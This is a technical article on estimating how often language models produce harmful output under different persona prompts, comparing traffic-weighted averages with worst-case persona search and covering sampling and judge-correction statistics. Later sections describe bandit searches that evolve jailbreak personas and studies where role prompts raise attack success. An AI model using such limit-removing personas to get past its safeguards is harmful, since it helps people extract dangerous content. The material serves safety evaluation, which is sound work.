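# Measuring harm across persona prompts: traffic-weighted averages and worst-case search

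## Persona prompts and two ways to measure their harm

A large language model produces text in reply to text. Most people use one through a product, which usually sends the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user types anything. The operator is the company or person who builds the product and writes the system prompt. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lets operators give the model a persona. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes much the same arrangement but uses the term "developer" instead of "operator".

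A persona prompt is a system prompt, or part of one, that assigns the model a role, character or personality. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models using little more than the words "You are a" and the name of a role. Commercial persona prompts tend to be longer. A tutoring site might make the model a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student, which is one of OpenAI's examples. An airline might make it a support agent and add a few rules. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against discussing the weather, presumably meant to keep customers from relying on the chatbot to predict flight delays. An entertainment app might give the model a name, a past and a temper, such as those of a retired smuggler who never breaks character, and have users who return to talk to her every evening.

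Most of what these products generate is harmless. But the same model can produce harmful output more often under one persona than under another, and an evaluator with a limited budget can't test every persona thoroughly. The evaluator can sample personas in proportion to their use, which estimates how much harm the deployed model does on average, or search for the persona under which the model behaves worst. Evaluators do some of each, but the two methods measure different quantities, and their results on the same model can differ by a factor of several hundred.

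### The harmful output rate

Both methods start from r(s), the harmful output rate of persona s. This is the share of responses under that persona that a fixed judge marks harmful, for a given mix of user requests. The judge can be a person or another model. The notation is a little misleading because it includes only the persona, while the requests and the judge can affect the rate just as much.

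The best-known evidence that personas matter is now old. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to assign personas to the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to say something bad about countries, religions, professions and so on, and scored the answers with Perspective, an automated classifier that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. The mean toxicity was 0.11 with no persona and 0.62 when the prompt told the model to speak like "a bad person". Each figure averages the highest score among five attempts, on requests that ask for nastiness, so 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of answers were harmful.

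Later work suggests that the effect persists in newer models. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, put personality descriptions into the system prompts of GPT-4.1 and four other models and found that scores on safety benchmarks shifted, although those benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) comes closer to measuring r(s). Its experiment gave Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and then gave it a harmful request from a fixed set of 440. One language model judged all the answers. The share of harmful answers depended on the role and was higher for "demon" than for "angel".

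What changes inside the model's behaviour when the system prompt changes? It might get worse at telling a dangerous request from an innocent one, or it might tell them apart as well as ever and simply refuse less. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They took the rate H at which a model refuses unsafe requests and the rate F at which it refuses safe ones, converted each to a z-score (its position on a standard normal curve), and computed two numbers:

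d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and c measures how reluctant the model is to refuse at all. Across 13 models and 72 system prompts, the kind of prompt had a much larger effect on c than on d′. Partial η², the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. Mean c fell from 0.553 under prompts that put answering first to 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it fell for all 13 models. If d′ is held at 2.37, roughly the study's average, this drop in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

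This finding is tentative. The prompts were safety instructions, such as "avoid helping with unsafe requests", and not personas, so applying the finding to personas is an inference. The three frontier models in the study were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, and a human rater who checked 105 of the automated labels agreed with 68.6% of them. Still, if personas work similarly, a persona can raise r(s) by making the model less inclined to refuse, without making it any worse at recognising danger. Refusals also limit r(s) as a measure of quality, because a persona under which the model refuses everything scores zero, the best possible score.

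### Requests and judges

Even small changes to the requests affect the measured harm. When Deshpande and colleagues changed their wording from "Say something bad about" to "Say something about", mean toxicity fell from 0.28 to 0.17. Requests differ much more in deployment, since people ask a maths tutor and a flirtatious smuggler for very different things. So there are two reasonable ways to define r(s). To measure how much harm a persona does in the world, an evaluator should use the requests that the persona's own users send. To isolate the effect of the persona, the evaluator should give every persona the same requests. Because of the users it attracts, a persona could look dangerous on the first definition but ordinary on the second.

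Much of the published evidence uses a different measure. Researchers who do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking models to find their weaknesses, usually report an attack success rate. This is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer under a stated attack and success rule. Because every request counted is harmful, an attack success rate of 5% is a far smaller problem than a harmful output rate of 5% on everyday traffic. The success rule can also inflate the figure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try has about a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 tries. The harmful output rate avoids this by counting each response once.

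The measured rate of harm also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical model outputs to eight automated judges from the research literature. On the same 520 responses from one Llama 3 model under attack, the share labeled harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the judges, while a human annotator labeled 5.0% harmful. For a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 on the same scores lowered the rate across two models from 4.6% to 1.3%.

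Judges can disagree about rankings as well as overall levels of harm. Wan and colleagues found one comparison in which the judge behind the 1.9% figure rated Llama 3 safer than Llama 2, while the judge behind the 7.7% figure rated it less safe. The first judge had missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews, and the second had flagged refusals as harmful, apparently because they mentioned bombs. The ranking of personas could also depend on the judge, for example when comparing a companion that answers in fiction with a support agent that names the topic it refuses to discuss.

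### The average and the maximum

An estimand is the quantity an evaluation sets out to measure, as distinct from the method used and the resulting number. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare attack success rates often compare estimates of different estimands, as if a medical trial compared two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another. Comparisons of harm across personas could have a similar problem, because "how harmful is this model across personas?" has at least two precise readings.

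The traffic-weighted average is

A = Σ w(s) r(s)

where w(s) is the traffic weight of persona s, meaning the share of deployed use that runs under it, and the sum runs over all the personas in use. If r(s) reflects each persona's own users, A is simply the fraction of all deployed responses that the judge would mark harmful. Multiply it by the number of responses a day and the result is a daily count of harmful responses.

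The worst-case rate is

M = max r(s), for s in S

where S is a stated set of personas. M takes no account of how many people use the worst persona, or whether anybody does.

Both definitions need an input from the evaluator. A needs traffic weights, which must come from usage records or a guess. M needs a boundary for S. If S contains every possible system prompt, it includes prompts that dictate a harmful passage and order the model to repeat it, so M is probably close to 1 for any model that follows instructions and tells us almost nothing. Workable boundaries include "the personas that operators used last month" and "any persona prompt under 200 words that our usage policy allows". These will generally give different values of M, so a worst-case rate should be reported with the S used to measure it.

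### An invented deployment

The invented figures below illustrate the gap between A and M for a model that produces 10 million responses a day under four groups of personas. Each rate is for responses to requests from the group's own users, scored by a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Group | Share of traffic | Responses a day | Harmful output rate | Harmful responses a day | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
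| 1. Plain assistant | 70% | 7,000,000 | 0.00001 | 70 | 6% |
| 2. Professional roles | 25% | 2,500,000 | 0.00002 | 50 | 5% |
| 3. Companions and characters | 4.9% | 490,000 | 0.001 | 490 | 44% |
| 4. Personas written to remove limits | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 | 45% |

The tutor and the support agent belong to the professional roles, and the smuggler to the companions. The personas written to remove limits are the ones whose authors want a model that never refuses. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives

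A = 0.7 × 0.00001 + 0.25 × 0.00002 + 0.049 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000111

or about 1,110 harmful responses a day. Treating the four groups as the members of S, M is 0.05, the rate of the limit-removing personas. That is about 450 times the average.

Both numbers are correct, but either one alone gives a poor picture of this model. About one response in 9,000 is harmful overall, while in one part of the product the rate is one in 20. That part receives only a thousandth of the traffic, yet it produces 45% of all the harm. The companions and characters produce almost as much, at a fiftieth of the rate, because far more people use them. An evaluator who looked only for the highest rate could miss them altogether.

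The example also shows how A and M respond to changes in traffic and in S. If the operators of the limit-removing personas double their traffic to 0.2%, at the expense of the plain assistant, A rises to about 0.000161 and M stays at 0.05. If the evaluator instead leaves those personas out of S because they break the usage policy, M drops from 0.05 to 0.001, even though the model behaves the same for its users.

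Grouping the personas is a simplification, because each group's rate is an average over many different persona prompts. If the limit-removing personas average 0.05, at least one of them must have a rate of 0.05 or higher, and its rate could be much higher. M is therefore at least as high when taken over single personas as when taken over groups.

The perfect judge is a bigger simplification. Write TPR for the share of truly harmful responses that a judge flags and FPR for the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate an evaluator should then expect to measure is

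measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

When the true rate is tiny, the second term can be much larger than the first. A judge might catch every harmful response and wrongly flag one harmless response in 10,000. Over a day of this deployment, it would add about 1,000 false alarms to the 1,110 real cases, nearly doubling the measured average to 0.000211. Among the 10,000 responses from the limit-removing personas, it would add about one false alarm to 500 real cases, which barely changes the measured rate.

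One in 10,000 is also a demanding standard. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the judge with the 1.9% figure wrongly flagged 6 of the 992 responses that the human annotator considered harmless, or about 60 in 10,000. Those responses came from models under attack, where borderline cases are common. A judge should do much better on everyday traffic, and it would have to before anyone could use it to measure an average this small.

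## The case for weighting personas by traffic

A harmful response does damage when somebody reads it or acts on it, so the damage from a persona depends on its traffic as well as its rate of harmful responses. In the invented deployment, halving that rate for the companion and character personas would prevent about 250 harmful responses a day, as many as halving the far higher rate for the limit-removing personas. If some harms are much worse than others, the evaluator can score each response for severity instead of marking it harmful or harmless, and weight the average score by traffic in the same way.

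Evaluators can also check the average against real traffic after release. An evaluator who estimates A at 0.000111 before release is predicting about 1,110 harmful responses a day, and can later estimate the actual number by sampling real traffic and using the same judge. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did roughly this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They regenerated replies to a uniform sample of past user turns, then repeated the measurement after release. Evaluators can't check the harmful output rate of a persona this way if nobody has deployed it.

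A score on hand-picked hard cases is much harder to relate to deployment. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model gave unsafe responses to 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts. OpenAI also regenerated replies to a sample of conversations resembling ordinary traffic, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The first figure is over 300 times the second, and nobody could have worked out the second from the first. OpenAI built the hard set around cases its existing models handled badly, so the score depends on which mistakes those models made and which of those mistakes OpenAI included.

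Even changes in such a score can mislead. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hard cases for hate, down from its predecessor's 0.943, and OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The 0.056% is also rough, because it relies on automated labels and on a method that OpenAI calls experimental and sometimes significantly biased. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would still be far below 17.8%. OpenAI tells readers not to treat error rates on its hard cases as typical of traffic, and it repeated the warning in September for the tests of teenage users in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

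### Choosing the unit of traffic

To weight personas by traffic, an evaluator has to decide what to count. The invented deployment uses responses, but an evaluator could instead count conversations, users, operators or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and these give different averages.

The share of users affected can be much larger than the share of messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal thoughts they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but these aren't quite comparable because only the message figure includes implicit signs. These figures describe users' distress, not harmful output,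 but a count of harmful output would show the same gap, because one bad message in a week is enough to count a user as affected, while that user's ordinary messages lower the share of messages that are bad.

Suppose that conversations in the invented deployment contain 4 responses with the plain assistant and the professional roles, 40 with the companions and characters, and 10 with the limit-removing personas, for a total of about 2.4 million conversations a day. The companions and characters produce 4.9% of all responses but have 0.5% of the conversations, so weighting each group's rate by its share of conversations gives an average of about 0.000039, roughly a third of A. The share of conversations with at least one harmful response is much higher, about one in 2,400 if failures within a conversation are independent.

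Weighting by tokens would give more weight to personas that write at length, such as the smuggler, than to a terse support agent. Weighting by operators would give a hobbyist with three users as much influence as an airline. This second method might suit an evaluator who wants to know how a typical product behaves, but it would be a very poor measure of how many people come to harm.

Whether to count responses or users depends on how the harm comes about. One answer with working instructions for a weapon is dangerous by itself, so it makes sense to count responses. Dependence on a companion builds up over weeks, so it is better to count users. The check after release has to use the same unit as the evaluation.

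The rest of this section counts responses and assumes that each sampled response comes from a different conversation. Responses in the same conversation tend to be similar, so 20,000 responses from 500 conversations would contain far less information than the formulas below imply.

### Random sampling and strata

The simplest estimator is a simple random sample. The evaluator draws n responses from traffic, has the judge label each one, and reports the fraction that are harmful. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated samples, is

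√(A(1 − A)/n)

Because A is very small, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by A) is close to 1/√(nA). Precision therefore depends on nA, the expected number of harmful responses. In the invented deployment, 20,000 responses contain 2.2 harmful ones on average, so the relative standard error is about 67% and there is an 11% chance of finding none. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 900,000 responses.

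Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups, samples each group separately and recombines the results:

Â = Σ w_g ȳ_g

where w_g is the traffic weight of group g and ȳ_g is the fraction of its sampled responses that the judge marked harmful. Each ȳ_g is right on average for its own group, and the weights come from traffic and not from the sample, so Â is right on average however the evaluator splits the draws. (Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased.) The split does affect the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

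Var(Â) = Σ w_g² r_g(1 − r_g)/n_g

where r_g is the group's harmful output rate and n_g is its number of draws. This formula treats the supply of responses as unlimited. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, give the version for a fixed pool, which replaces 1/n_g with 1/n_g − 1/N_g, where N_g is the size of the group. The correction only matters when the sample takes up a sizeable part of a group, and the calculations here ignore it.

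The obvious split gives each group draws in proportion to its traffic. In the invented deployment, this reduces the relative standard error only from 67% to 66%. It removes random variation in how many draws each group gets, but that accounts for only about 2% of the variance. The rest comes from chance in whether individual responses within a group are harmful. The limit-removing personas still get only 20 draws, and the evaluator expects one harmful response among them.

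A better split gives more draws to groups where an extra draw reduces the variance more. One more draw from group g lowers the variance by about w_g² r_g(1 − r_g)/n_g². If this figure is higher for one group than for another, moving a draw from the second to the first improves the estimate, so at the best split it is equal for all groups. That happens when

n_g is proportional to w_g √(r_g(1 − r_g))

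Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) credits to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives more draws to groups that are large or have variable outcomes. If a group's harm rate is r, the variance of its outcomes is r(1 − r), which is almost the same as r when harm is rare. Draws relative to traffic are proportional to the square root of this variance, so a group with 100 times the harm rate gets about ten times as many draws relative to its traffic.

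| Group | Share of traffic | Proportional draws | Expected harmful | Neyman draws | Expected harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 70% | 14,000 | 0.14 | 8,684 | 0.09 |
| Professional roles | 25% | 5,000 | 0.10 | 4,386 | 0.09 |
| Companions and characters | 4.9% | 980 | 0.98 | 6,075 | 6.1 |
| Personas written to remove limits | 0.1% | 20 | 1.0 | 855 | 43 |

With the same 20,000 draws, Neyman allocation lowers the relative standard error to about 32%. A simple random sample would need around 85,000 responses to match that. The evaluator also learns much more about the limit-removing personas, the most dangerous group. With 43 harmful responses in 855 draws, the relative standard error for their harm rate is about 15%, so estimating the average this way doesn't require neglecting them.

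Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the safest personas. The plain assistant causes only 6% of the harm but accounts for 43% of the variance under Neyman allocation. The evaluator will probably find no harmful responses among the 8,684 draws from the plain assistant. The usual 95% upper limit after n draws without a failure is about 3/n, which here is 0.00035. Multiplied by the plain assistant's 70% share of traffic, that is 0.00024, more than twice the true average for the whole deployment. So after 20,000 draws in total, the evaluator still couldn't rule out that the plain assistant does more harm than all the other personas combined. Calculating the standard error from the sample in the usual way would understate this uncertainty, because a group with no observed failures would appear to contribute none.

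In practice, Neyman allocation requires the rates the evaluator is trying to measure, but a rough guess is enough. Even with no knowledge of the rates, giving each of the four groups 5,000 draws yields a relative standard error of about 37%, which is most of the improvement from 67% to 32%. Rates from an earlier model, scores from an automated judge, or a small pilot sample could improve on that. If a pilot is used, groups with no failures in it must still get some draws, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) ensures by adding a small constant to the pilot counts.

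Tests on real data show smaller gains and some losses. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), proportional stratified sampling had about 91% of the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) of uniform sampling, and an approximate Neyman rule had about 84%. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, studied how to divide human reviews between two groups when an automated judge is more reliable on one of them. Letting the review rates differ saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when the judge's reliability differed greatly between the groups, and barely 2% when it differed moderately. Smaller gains are expected because the groups in these studies were far more alike than the personas in the invented deployment, whose rates differ by a factor of 5,000.

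Liu and colleagues found that allocating labels by a poor guess of their variability can substantially increase error. They used 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each, all already labeled by people for whether the cited evidence supported the answer. They sorted the answers into ten strata by an automatic score, then used the same scores to guess how variable the human labels would be in each stratum and allocated the labels accordingly. Compared with proportional draws from the same strata, this allocation reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one of the others. In that system's top stratum, the automatic scores put the probability that the evidence supported each answer close to 1, so the rule cut the stratum from 25 labels to 5, even though people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported.

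An evaluator who is sure that support agents never misbehave could make the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues made the predicted probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests. When they made the probabilities less extreme, the error fell in 20. They recommend starting with proportional draws from strata based on judge scores, which is sensible for their data because failures are common and the scores separate good answers from bad ones. For one system, leaving out the strata nearly tripled the mean squared error. But for harms as rare as those in the invented deployment, proportional draws from persona groups barely help, and splitting the draws equally among the groups is a better default.

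### Importance sampling for the long tail

Strata are enough when an evaluator can sort personas into a few groups with known traffic shares and fairly similar rates within each group. They guarantee every group a fixed number of draws, and the results are easy to explain. They work less well on a platform where users write their own characters, which may have a huge number of persona prompts, most of them unique and used in only a few conversations. No prompt gets enough traffic to be its own stratum, and any broad group will mix harmless characters with dangerous ones.

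Importance sampling gives each persona its own chance of selection instead. Write p(s) for the traffic weight of persona s, which earlier formulas called w(s), and q(s) for the probability that the evaluator draws it. The function q is the proposal distribution. For each draw, the evaluator picks a persona from q, takes a request from that persona's users, generates a response and records Y = 1 if the judge marks it harmful and Y = 0 otherwise. The estimate is

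Â = (1/n) Σ Y_i p(s_i)/q(s_i)

A persona drawn at ten times its share of traffic counts for a tenth as much, so the oversampling cancels out. To see this, take the expected value of a single term. The evaluator draws persona s with probability q(s), and the response is then harmful with probability r(s), so the expected value is

Σ q(s) r(s) p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s) r(s) = A

The estimator is therefore unbiased for any q with q(s) > 0 for every persona that appears in traffic and can fail. If q(s) = 0 for such a persona, the sum omits its harm and the estimate is too low on average. An evaluator who skipped the plain assistant because it seemed safe would miss 6% of the harm in the invented deployment and could not detect the omission from the sample.

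The evaluator often has a log of past responses and doesn't need to estimate p(s) for each prompt. The evaluator can use an easily computed score, such as whether the prompt forbids refusals, to set each logged response's chance of selection, then weight each selected response by the inverse of that chance. Kim calls this inverse probability weighting and traces it to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). The evaluator knows the weights exactly because they come from probabilities the evaluator set, whereas researchers in other fields often have to guess them because they don't control who answers a survey.

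The variance of the estimator is

Var(Â) = (1/n) [Σ p(s)² r(s)/q(s) − A²]

and the proposal that minimises it has q(s) proportional to p(s)√r(s). Applied to the four groups of the invented deployment, this gives almost the same split as Neyman allocation and the same relative standard error of about 32%.

Without the square root, each persona would be drawn in proportion to the harm it causes, p(s)r(s). The variance would then be A(1 − A)/n, the same as for a simple random sample, so finding the dangerous personas would not improve precision. The plain assistant would receive only 6% of the draws, and each harmful response found there would carry a weight of about 11.

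More extreme proposals do worse than random sampling. Suppose an evaluator worried about the dangerous personas gives 90% of the draws to the limit-removing group, 8% to the companions and characters, and 1% to each of the others. The relative standard error is then about 160%. Each harmful response from the plain assistant has a weight of 70, but with only 200 draws the evaluator will almost never see one. In over 99% of samples, neither the plain assistant nor the professional roles produce a failure. The estimate from these samples is about 11% too low on average, and the relative standard error calculated from the sample is only about 40%. In the rare sample that includes a harmful response from the plain assistant, that single response pushes the estimate to more than 30 times the true value. Taking half the draws from ordinary traffic limits every weight to 2 and reduces the relative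 standard error to about 50%.

Importance sampling with a good proposal can be more precise than stratified sampling when personas within a stratum have different rates. Suppose that 98% of companion traffic runs under personas with a rate of 0.0001 and 2% under personas with a rate of 0.0451, so the average is still 0.001. An evaluator who can tell the two kinds apart, even roughly, can sample more of the second. With the ideal proposal, the relative standard error falls from 32% to 27%. This improvement is modest, and an evaluator who can identify only two kinds of companion could get the same improvement by making them separate strata. Importance sampling is more useful when prompts differ more gradually and are harder to divide into groups.

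A set of hand-picked hard cases also lacks weights. Its builders sampled from some proposal distribution but didn't record the probability of choosing each case, so nobody can correct for the selection. If they had drawn the cases from traffic with known probabilities, and every prompt that can fail had a chance of being drawn, the same cases could have been used to estimate the traffic-weighted average.

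Researchers also apply importance sampling to the random variation among a model's answers to one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a less safe model and reweights them to estimate how often the target model would give a harmful one. This could reduce the number of samples needed to measure a very low r(s), but the evaluator would still have to decide which personas and requests to try.

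### Correcting a biased judge

So far the judge has made no mistakes. A real evaluator usually has an automated judge that can label everything cheaply but imperfectly, and enough money for people to label a small part. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimate = (average judge label over all responses) + (average of human label minus judge label over the human-checked responses)

The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. If the judge marks too many responses harmful, the human labels will be lower on average and the correction will be negative. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but, with enough human labels, doesn't bias it. PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number chosen from the data, so that an uninformative judge has little influence. With strata, the evaluator does this within each group and combines the groups'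 estimates using their weights.

Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested these methods with GLIDE, their open-source library. They used 568 records of conversations between users and AI agents in five fields, including finance and programming. Experts had labelled the agent's behaviour a security risk in 52.5% of the records, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled it a risk in 65.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the overall rate, then repeated this 1,000 times with a different set of labels visible each time.

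| Method | Average width of 90% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 0.164 | 100 |
| PPI++ with a uniform sample | 0.137 | 143 |
| More labels where the judge was unsure | 0.135 | 148 |
| PPI++ with five strata and Neyman allocation | 0.131 | 157 |

All four methods produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should. The judge's labels alone gave a much narrower interval, 6.6 percentage points wide, but it was centred 13 points too high, so all of it lay above the true rate.

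Most of the gain came from using the judge, with strata and Neyman allocation together adding the equivalent of only 14 more labels. Kim's sample-size formula suggests that the judge's correlation of 0.59 with the experts limits the total. For a uniform sample of this size, the formula gives about 140 equivalent labels, close to the 143 that Martinon and colleagues found. Having the judge label an unlimited number of further conversations would raise the formula's figure only to about 153, so a better judge would help more.

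The experiment also used fewer human labels than Martinon and colleagues advise for this kind of interval. They recommend at least 50 per stratum, but the experiment had 100 labels across five strata, an average of 20. The intervals still performed well, which is encouraging, though the fields were similar enough that one wouldn't expect the intervals to fail badly.

The correction can fail when harm is rare. In the earlier example, the judge's false alarms on one harmless response in 10,000 nearly doubled the measured average. If people check 100 random responses, there is only about a 2% chance that the judge has flagged any of them, so the correction will almost always be zero and leave the error in place.

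It is better to have people check every response that the judge flags, because a single false alarm from the plain assistant would raise the estimate by 73% of its true value. The Neyman sample of 20,000 would contain about 51 flagged responses, of which two, on average, would be false alarms.

Another approach is to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, the rates at which it flags harmful and harmless responses, and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

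true rate = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, refine this by estimating all three rates together and keeping the judge's error rates within limits set by the human labels. They also let the error rates differ between strata, which reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried. This seems well suited to personas, since a judge might often misread a companion's fiction but hardly ever misread a support agent. For rare harms, though, the subtraction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR. If the true FPR were 0.00012 and the evaluator believed it was 0.0001, the corrected average would be 18% too high.

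Missed harm is harder to check for than false alarms. People have to look for it by reading responses that the judge passed as harmless, and nearly all of those really are harmless. If they read 500 at random and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful responses among all the responses the judge passed is about 0.6%, which is 54 times the average the evaluator is trying to measure.

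## The case for searching for the worst persona

The traffic weights in A reflect past choices by operators, who write the persona prompts, and users, who pick among them. Those choices can change by next month, and nothing about the model keeps the limit-removing personas at 0.1% of traffic. If somebody finds a persona under which the model rarely refuses, they can post it on a forum, and anyone who can write a system prompt can copy it in seconds.

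Such a persona has zero weight in past traffic, so it adds nothing to A whether its harmful output rate is 0.001 or 1. Importance sampling doesn't help, because however often an evaluator draws the persona, the formula multiplies each harmful response by p(s)/q(s), which is zero. Suppose someone writes a persona with a rate of 0.3 just after the model's release in the invented deployment, and it attracts 0.1% of traffic. That would add 3,000 harmful responses a day to the 1,110 the evaluator predicted, and sampling from old traffic could not have revealed them.

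A search for the worst persona doesn't need traffic records. The evaluator can test any persona that somebody could plausibly write, including ones nobody has written yet.

High rates also take far fewer responses to measure than low ones. Estimating a rate of 0.05 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,900 responses, while estimating A that precisely in the invented deployment takes about 210,000, even with Neyman allocation. Most of the effort in a worst-case evaluation therefore goes into finding the persona.

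### How a persona search works

A persona search has a set of candidates, a score for each candidate, a rule for dividing trials among them, and a rule for stopping. The candidates, which form the set S in the definition of M, can be a fixed list or one that grows as a program writes variations on earlier candidates. The score is usually the attack success rate under the persona.

With few trials, this score is very noisy. A persona with a true rate of 0.05 has a 36% chance of producing no harmful responses in 20 trials, so a search that dropped every candidate with no harmful responses in its first 20 trials would often drop the worst one. Giving every candidate hundreds of trials would avoid this, but most of the trials would go to harmless personas.

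Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. A common solution is to rank the candidates by an upper confidence bound, which is the observed rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score(s) = r̂(s) + c √(2 ln N / n(s))

Here r̂(s) is the share of harmful responses in the trials of persona s so far, n(s) is the number of those trials, N is the number of trials across all personas, and c sets the size of the bonus. The next trial goes to the persona with the highest score, which can result from a high observed rate or from few trials.

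Suppose a search with c = 0.1 has run 1,000 trials. The model has responded harmfully in 30 of 600 trials under one persona (5%) and in 1 of 50 under another (2%). Their scores are about 0.065 and 0.073, so the search tests the second, less-tested persona next. If that persona's rate stays near 2%, its score falls below the first persona's after about 20 more trials, and the search returns to the first.

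The search can stop when the budget runs out or when the highest rate has not risen for some number of rounds. The evaluator should then retest the highest-scoring persona on fresh requests, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 100 personas all have a true rate of 0.05 and each gets 20 trials, there is an 80% chance that at least one scores 20% or more. A retest corrects that persona's rate, but a persona the search never tried could still be worse.

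In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a version of this rule in a search that generates new candidates from old ones. A candidate's bonus shrank each time the search generated new candidates from it. They also pooled each candidate's results with those of its descendants, discounting the descendants' results by 20% per generation. If a candidate produced 10 harmful responses in 100 trials and its only descendant produced 40 in 100, the pooled rate would be (10 + 0.8 × 40)/(100 + 0.8 × 100), or about 23%. The search improved quickly and then got stuck when they removed the bonus, and it improved more slowly when they removed the pooling.

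The search ran for 40 generations against two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Without a persona, neither model gave a harmful answer to any of 100 requests that the search had not used. Under the 35 highest-scoring personas, Qwen answered harmfully 99% of the time and Llama 78%. These personas were in the user's message, not the system prompt, so the figures might differ for an operator's persona. A search took about five hours on four consumer graphics cards, so people who want to misuse a model can afford to run one.

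### Ordinary role prompts

Evaluators need to search for the worst persona if some dangerous personas look harmless, since they can't pick those out by reading. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless-looking personas can be dangerous in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used seven open models, 50 harmful requests and three published attacks, which disguise or add to a request so that the model is more likely to answer it. They prepared each attack against the model in its default state, then sent the same text to the model under each of five short prompts, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits.

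In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt raised the attack success rate above the default. The biggest increase was for Llama-2-7B, where changing only the system prompt raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%.

The count of 18 is about what we would expect if the six prompts were interchangeable. The default would then have the highest success rate in about a sixth of the 21 combinations, and some other prompt would beat it in 17 or 18. In nine of the 18 cases, the attack succeeded on only one or two more requests out of 50. Across all 105 comparisons between a personality prompt and the default, attack success rose in 52, fell in 33 and stayed the same in 20, so the personality prompts didn't make the models consistently easier to attack. But an evaluator who tested only the default would usually have underestimated the highest rate, sometimes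 by a lot.

The jump from 2% to 58% is real but depends on the test conditions. On a larger set of 520 requests, the same prompt raised attack success from 1.5% to 53.9%. On two other sets, the attack never succeeded against this model under any prompt, though those results come from a cruder judge that looks for refusal phrases. Park and colleagues also ran their main tests at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely next token. At temperature 1, which allows more random choices, the default rate for this attack was already 20%.

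They also tried 15 role prompts drawn at random from a filtered public collection of user-contributed prompts. These covered ordinary jobs such as editing résumés and teaching English. On Llama-2-13B, where the attack succeeded 14% of the time by default, 11 of the 15 prompts raised the success rate, and the changes ranged from −10 to +50 percentage points. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, all 15 raised it, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. The prompt that raised the rate most on the larger model produced the fourth-lowest rate on the smaller one. Someone reading the prompts would be unlikely to predict this.

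All of these results depend on an attack. When Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without one, the success rate was 0% on every model, under the default and all five personality prompts. This matters as much as the jump to 58%, because it means that changing the personality made no measurable difference for users who ask plainly, and a search over these five prompts would have found nothing. With 50 requests, a result of zero is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% for any one model and prompt. The models are also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer much about the best models of late 2026 from either the large shifts or the zeros.

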